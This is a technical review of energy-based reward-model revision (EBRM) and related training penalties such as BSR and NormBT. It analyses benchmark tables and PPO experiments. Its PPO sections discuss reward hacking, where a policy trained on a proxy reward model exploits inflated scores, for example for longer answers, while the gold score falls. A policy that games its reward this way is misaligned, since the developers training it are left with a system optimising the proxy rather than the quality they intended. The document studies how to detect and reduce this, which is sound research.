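The average rises by 1.06 points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.9. Because both models ranked the same pairs, the difference is probably more reliable than it appears, but checking this would require knowing how many pairs they ranked differently. In chat, EBRM ranks ten fewer pairs correctly than the base model. Lochab and Zhang present one pair that both models rank correctly as evidence that EBRM does not harm correct rankings, but the chat result contradicts this. They suggest that chat is too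 subjective to give the network clear distinctions to learn, and note that other revised reward models have also lost accuracy there.

In chat-hard and safety, EBRM's accuracy is still well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its improvement over the base model in those two categories is hard to interpret, because adding random noise to the base model's scores would also move accuracy towards 50%. Replacing the base model's choice with a coin toss in 9% of chat pairs, 24% of chat-hard pairs and 17% of safety pairs would reproduce EBRM's results in all three categories. EBRM has a source of such noise, because it starts its search for the most plausible reward at a random point whenever the base reward is extreme.

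Noise can't be the whole explanation. It would have lowered the reasoning score, which rose by a point, and it could not have raised RMB accuracy from below 50% to above 50% on helpfulness, or from 52% to 58% on harmlessness. The results on the RMB pairs are the best evidence that EBRM adds real information to the ranking.

### Larger base models

Lochab and Zhang repeated the benchmark tests with two larger models from the Pythia family and with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model:

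| Base model | RMB average, base | RMB average, EBRM | RewardBench average, base | RewardBench average, EBRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 44 million | 42.66 | 45.98 | 55.10 | 56.16 |
| Pythia, 1.3 billion | 38.77 | 41.12 | 58.18 | 59.13 |
| Pythia, 2.6 billion | 40.13 | 42.63 | 57.02 | 58.22 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 66.69 | 66.86 | 93.14 | 93.43 |

The gain is similar for all three Pythia models, at 2.4 to 3.3 points on RMB and about 1 point on RewardBench. Chat accuracy fell each time, from 81.84 to 80.73 with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 81.01 to 79.61 with the 2.6-billion one, while safety rose by 3.5 and 4.4 points. These two models are thirty and sixty times the size of the smallest, so the pattern is unlikely to be luck. With the 1.3-billion model, an ensemble that averaged three reward models beat EBRM in one category, reasoning, by 78.60 to 76.61.

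Larger Pythia models did not perform better on the RMB tasks. Even with EBRM, the 2.6-billion-parameter model only matched the 44-million-parameter model without it. All three Pythia models were trained on the same AlpacaFarm data, so a flaw in that data may matter more here than model size.

With Skywork, the gain almost disappeared. Chat and reasoning accuracy on RewardBench did not change. Chat-hard rose from 88.60 to 89.69, or five more pairs out of 456, and safety rose from 92.58 to 92.66, or less than one pair. On RMB, harmlessness was practically unchanged, at 72.43 for pairs and 56.26 for best-of-$n$. The only visible gain there was on helpfulness pairs, from 76.36 to 77.01.

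EBRM removed 5.8% of the 44-million-parameter model's average error on RMB, but only 0.5% of Skywork's. Skywork still gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong on that benchmark, so a shortage of errors doesn't explain its small gain. It seems more likely that EBRM corrects a particular kind of fault that the Pythia models have and Skywork mostly lacks.

Lochab and Zhang also used separate Skywork settings for the two benchmarks, with two training passes for RewardBench and one for RMB. A developer must choose one setting before knowing which questions users will ask. The whole gain is about five pairs, which could result from trying a few settings and keeping the best, without any real improvement.

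### Training a policy on the revised scores

To test for reward hacking, Lochab and Zhang followed the setup of Coste and colleagues. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy with PPO for 3,000 steps, using a KL penalty weight of 0, 0.01 or 0.1. The policy's reward came from the base model, one of the three ensemble rules or EBRM, and the 7-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm model served as the gold reward model.

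EBRM performed best at every KL penalty weight. Its gold score peaked higher than the other methods' scores and began to fall later. Every method's score eventually fell, so EBRM delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At a weight of 0.1, the gap between methods narrowed because the penalty kept all the policies close to the starting model. EBRM therefore helps most when a developer uses little or no KL penalty.

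A revision that only shrank the rewards could also delay the fall by making the KL penalty relatively heavier, but this can't explain the result at a weight of 0, where there is no penalty. Gao and colleagues found that, for a given reward model, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a policy that moved more slowly should reach the same peak later, not a higher one. If EBRM's peak really is higher, its scores must have pushed the policy in a somewhat better direction. Plotting the gold score against KL divergence instead of training steps would show this directly.

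This result is tentative. Lochab and Zhang published smoothed curves without reporting how much repeated runs varied, and PPO runs can differ substantially by chance. Their ensembles had three members, while Coste and colleagues used five and saw a clear benefit from adding the fourth. The policy runs also used the small Pythia setup. The Skywork benchmarks suggest that a better base model leaves EBRM little to correct. If so, EBRM would probably delay hacking less as well, but no one has trained a policy on Skywork's revised scores to test this.

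### What the published examples reveal

The eight examples in the paper's appendix are the only place where individual scores before and after revision are visible. Lochab and Zhang chose them to illustrate inflated scores, so they don't show how often EBRM succeeds, but they do limit the possible explanations. Here are five of them:

| Prompt | Preferred answer, base | Preferred answer, EBRM | Rejected answer, base | Rejected answer, EBRM |
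|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech on why one gender is superior | 7.10 | 6.46 | 10.59 | 0.49 |
| Story about a rabbit and a squirrel | 6.25 | 5.83 | 9.56 | 1.89 |
| Keeping a healthy work-life balance | 3.48 | 3.07 | 7.54 | 2.43 |
| Air traffic connections in Africa | 8.65 | 7.22 | 8.73 | 2.60 |
| Words to fill a gap in a sentence | 4.55 | 3.51 | 7.80 | 2.26 |

Moving each preferred answer's base reward a fifth of the way towards 0.62, the average base reward on the training data, predicts EBRM's scores for all eight preferred answers with a typical error of 0.3. The same rule would put the rejected answers between 6.2 and 8.6, but EBRM scored them between 0.5 and 2.9.

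The air traffic example is the most informative because its two answers had almost the same base reward, 8.65 and 8.73, yet EBRM separated them by 4.6 points. No formula based only on the base reward could do this. Either the energy network used information in the embeddings that distinguishes the two answers, or the two searches happened to stop at different peaks.

In all eight examples the rejected answer is longer, though only slightly in one case. The rejected story is long and lively but is about a hedgehog and a chipmunk. The rejected answer to the gap-filling question repeats variations of "I'll do my best to help" dozens of times. The base model seems to strongly favor longer answers, and EBRM counteracted this bias in these cases.

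A weaker bias toward longer responses would explain much of the benchmark pattern. A refusal is usually shorter than the harmful response, so harmlessness accuracy should rise. Accuracy should also rise on chat-hard pairs, many of which compare a plain, correct answer with a polished one that misses the instruction. The ordinary chat pairs mostly compare a strong model with a weaker one, and if the strong model also writes more, a weaker length bias would lower accuracy. This is only a conjecture, but comparing accuracy on pairs of similar length with accuracy on the rest would be an easy way to check it.

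It isn't obvious how training on the base model's own scores could weaken a bias of the base model. It probably could because the answers in question are unlike anything in the training data. A reward of 10.59 is 4.3 standard deviations above the training average of 0.62, and if the rewards were normally distributed, only about one training response in 125,000 would score that high. The base model's last layer is linear, so it extends the trend in length even to these answers. The energy network was trained on almost no examples for which a reward near 10 was right, so it may give them a more typical score.

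### Smoothing, the filter and the restart

Three features of EBRM could produce such corrections. Its small network, trained with heavy dropout, smooths over differences between similar embeddings. Its data filter removes pairs that the base model ranked wrongly. Its search restarts from a random value between $-2$ and 2 whenever the base reward is outside that range.

The filter is the only component Lochab and Zhang tested separately, by training a version of EBRM without it and using both versions in PPO. The filtered version reached higher gold scores at low KL penalties, but at a penalty of 0.1 the filter made little difference. They describe the unfiltered version's performance as reasonable but don't state whether it still beat the base model, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the filter. They ran this test only in PPO, so the filter's effect on the benchmarks is also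 unknown.

Their explanation is that badly ranked pairs give conflicting signals. But the training loss ignores which response won, so such pairs don't conflict with the rest of the training data. The filter does change which examples remain, because it drops preferred responses with relatively low scores and rejected responses with relatively high ones. In the remaining data, high rewards are more reliably associated with the features of preferred responses, and a network that smooths over its examples could learn this association.

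The other two experiments varied the training noise. Chat accuracy rose steadily as the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the negatives increased from 1.5 to 3.5. It also rose with $\beta$, which sets how much noise the positives receive, but too large a $\beta$ hurt accuracy on safety and chat-hard. A perfectly fitted curve would peak at the base reward for any $\sigma$ and $\beta$, so these changes in ranking are evidence that imperfect fitting determines EBRM's corrections.

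The effect of $\sigma$ may also be related to the restart. If an answer has a base reward of 7, the search might start at 0. With $\sigma = 3.5$, that starting point is two standard deviations from the base reward, and about 17 of the 768 negatives fall below it, so the network learns the shape of the curve there. With $\sigma = 1.5$, the distance is 4.7 standard deviations, and practically no negatives fall that far out. The search would then start on a part of the curve that training never shaped, and could move in the wrong direction or stall. If good chat answers tend to have high base rewards, wide noise would help chat mainly by letting the search return to those rewards.

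Roughly 40% of searches restart from a random value. If the two rewards in a pair were independent, about 64% of pairs would involve at least one of these restarts. About two thirds of the restarts are for responses with base rewards above 2.

Two observations count against the restart as the main cause. First, all eight preferred answers in the examples also had base rewards above 2, so their searches started from random values too, yet they ended close to the base reward, in one case as high as 7.22. The search can evidently climb that far when the curve slopes that way. Second, the rewards of the 1.3-billion-parameter Pythia model have a standard deviation of 4.09. Lochab and Zhang report using the same settings for it, so about 62% of its searches would have started at random, yet its gains were no larger than those of the 44-million-parameter model. Neither observation is conclusive,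 because the searches for the rejected answers may have stalled on a flat part of the curve.

### What plain clipping would show

Clipping is a far simpler way to deal with extreme rewards. It replaces every reward above 2 with 2 and every reward below $-2$ with $-2$, and it needs no energy network or search. Lochab and Zhang don't compare EBRM with clipping.

Clipping would rank responses poorly. All sixteen base rewards in the published examples are above 2, so clipping would turn all eight pairs into ties. Among 16 responses whose rewards follow the training distribution, four or five would tie for first place, and best-of-$n$ selection would have to choose among them at random. Clipping can never reverse a wrong ranking, but if a benchmark counts a tie as half right, clipping would raise accuracy in categories where the base model is worse than guessing. This is another reason to interpret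 the chat-hard and safety results cautiously.

Comparing EBRM with clipped rewards would be most useful in PPO, because a policy gains nothing by pushing a clipped reward past 2. If a policy trained on clipped rewards reached the same gold score as one trained on EBRM and kept it for as long, EBRM's benefit in training would come from limiting extreme scores, and developers could get it without an energy network. If clipping delayed the fall in gold score but gave a lower peak, the energy network would be contributing information about the quality of individual responses, as the examples suggest it does.

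Other simple comparisons would separate the remaining causes:

| Possible cause | What Lochab and Zhang varied | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Filter on or off, in PPO only | The same on both benchmarks |
| Smoothing by a small network | Indirectly, through the training noise | A network of the same size that predicts the base reward by ordinary regression |
| Random restart and unfinished searches | Nothing | The highest point of the same curve, found on a grid |
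| Limiting extreme rewards | Nothing | Clipping |

The regression network is perhaps the most important of these comparisons. It would use the same embeddings, dropout and training targets as EBRM but return a single number instead of a distribution. If it ranked responses as well as EBRM, the improvement would not come from the energy function, and a scalar model with a small correction network could rank them equally well in one pass instead of up to 50 search steps. All the comparisons in the table could reuse stored embeddings, so the benchmark versions would take minutes to run.

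### Restraining rewards during training

One can also try to stop a reward model from learning extreme scores in the first place. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). (This is a different Hong from the one behind Energy Preference Alignment.) For a batch $B$ of comparisons, the loss becomes

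$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) + r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\right)^2.$$

The expression in the large brackets is the average reward in the batch, so the penalty grows as that average moves away from zero. Eisenstein and colleagues applied a similar term to each pair separately, to give the members of an ensemble a common zero point.

The reasoning behind BSR starts from the last layer, where the reward is the product of the weight vector's length, the embedding's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Hong, Lee and colleagues found that the weight vector's length stays close to 1 during training. The Bradley-Terry loss always falls as the gap between the two responses' rewards grows, and training widens this gap by moving their embeddings further apart. The embeddings' lengths then vary more from response to response, which the researchers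 identify as the main source of overoptimisation. With BSR, the lengths varied much less and stayed in the same range on unfamiliar data.

The variation in length looks more like a symptom than a cause. In the paper's plots for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the lengths range only from about 91 to 93. At a fixed angle, that difference changes the reward by about 2%, so most of the difference between an ordinary reward and an extreme one must come from the angle.

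The paper also describes the penalty as pulling back rewards with unusually large magnitudes and prints a gradient proportional to each response's own reward, but the penalty in the printed loss has the same slope for every response. For a batch of two pairs with rewards 10 and 1, and 0 and $-1$, the average is 2.5 and the penalty, before the factor $\lambda$, is 6.25. Its slope is 1.25 for each of the four rewards, so it pushes all of them down equally. The printed gradient would give slopes of 5, 0.5, 0 and $-0.5$, which are the slopes of a different penalty, the average squared reward.

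As written, BSR restrains extreme rewards only indirectly. It does not penalize a pair scored 10 and $-10$, but it does penalize a pair scored 10 and 9 unless other pairs in the batch balance it. Over many random batches, the penalty therefore discourages the reward model from scoring every response to a prompt very high or very low. The effect weakens as batches grow, because the average reward in a large batch is close to zero anyway. Anyone comparing BSR with clipping or EBRM should check which penalty the released code computes.

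These experiments tested unfamiliar data more systematically than EBRM's did. Hong, Lee and colleagues trained reward models from the Llama and Qwen families on 51,200 comparisons, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. They tested each one on familiar prompts and response writers, on new prompts, on responses from four language models absent from the training data, and on new prompts and new writers together. Models trained with BSR agreed with ArmoRM more than those trained with the plain loss or three alternatives. One alternative, from a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues, encourages large gaps even more than the plain loss does. They included it to test their diagnosis and predicted that it would do worse than the plain loss.

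Hong, Lee and colleagues report more than 5% higher accuracy on complex preference tasks with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on its scores wrote answers 40% shorter than one trained on the plain model's scores, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7%. Shorter, better answers are consistent with a reward model that no longer over-rewards length. EBRM's published examples suggest the same, but Lochab and Zhang don't report answer lengths for their trained policies.

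BSR adds almost no overhead, but a developer has to apply it while training the reward model, whereas EBRM can be added to a finished one. Combining the two would be a good test of what EBRM contributes. If EBRM stopped helping once its base model had been trained with BSR, its gains on the Pythia models would mostly come from correcting a badly trained base model.

### An outside test of the training penalty

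Another group has tested BSR, with a less favourable result. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, trained reward models from Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on 80,000 comparisons and measured their accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training method | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry loss | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 | 72.25 |
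| With BSR | 95.25 | 40.35 | 78.92 | 74.40 | 72.23 |
| With a limit on the size of each update | 95.53 | 39.69 | 77.57 | 77.96 | 72.69 |
| NormBT | 95.81 | 39.80 | 77.97 | 80.71 | 73.57 |

BSR made no difference to the average, which shows that its benefit on benchmarks depends on the setting. Xie and colleagues did not test policy training, so the result doesn't refute the claim that BSR helps there. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for text and images, tried a related penalty that pulls the rewards in each pair towards zero, but left it out of the recommended recipe.

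NormBT is Xie and colleagues' own method. They noticed that the size of each training update is the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two responses' embeddings. A correct program and the same program with one bug have almost identical embeddings, so the model learns little from ranking them wrongly. It learns a lot from a refusal and a harmful answer, even if it already ranks them correctly, because their embeddings are far apart. NormBT divides each pair's loss by this distance, relative to a running average, which raised reasoning accuracy by 5.3 points. In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 402 responses, reward models trained with NormBT also selected responses with higher gold scores than those trained with the plain loss.

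EBRM raises the RewardBench score much less than a change of starting model and training data does. The scalar Gemma model scores 72.25 without EBRM, while the 2.6-billion-parameter Pythia model scores 58.22 with it. These models differ in both starting model and training data, so we can't tell which matters more, but together they account for about 14 points, compared with EBRM's 1.2. NormBT gains about as much as EBRM, 1.3 points, without an extra network or search, though it requires retraining the reward model.

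### Replications and later uses

No one seems to have published an independent replication of EBRM, or later work that uses it to train a language model, although Lochab and Zhang released their code. All the evidence for EBRM therefore comes from the original paper.

The name makes such work harder to search for. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026) uses EBRM for a model that solves problems by adjusting a sequence of internal vectors until their energy is low, and does not involve human preferences. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) is closer in subject. Its Energy Outcome Reward Model gives correct chains of reasoning low energy and incorrect ones high energy. But it gives each chain a single energy and learns from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the negative of its energy is just a scalar reward.

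EBRM also appears to have no results on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench in which a model mostly has to pick one good answer out of four. Skywork already scores 93% on the original. On RewardBench 2, the Gemma model with the plain loss scores only 30.08%, and NormBT raises this to 34.17%, so a method that corrects a reward model's mistakes would have plenty of room to improve the score.

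Paraphrasing responses would test the smoothing explanation more directly. *reWordBench* (2025) examines how rewording inputs affects reward models, and proposes training them to give paraphrases similar scores. On the chat-hard pairs, this training roughly halved the accuracy lost to rewording, and language models aligned with the more robust reward models won up to 59% of comparisons against those aligned with a standard one. If EBRM works by smoothing over similar embeddings, paraphrasing a response should change its scores less than the base model's. If the random restart matters more, paraphrasing should change EBRM's scores more than the base model's, and the scores should differ even between two runs on the same text.
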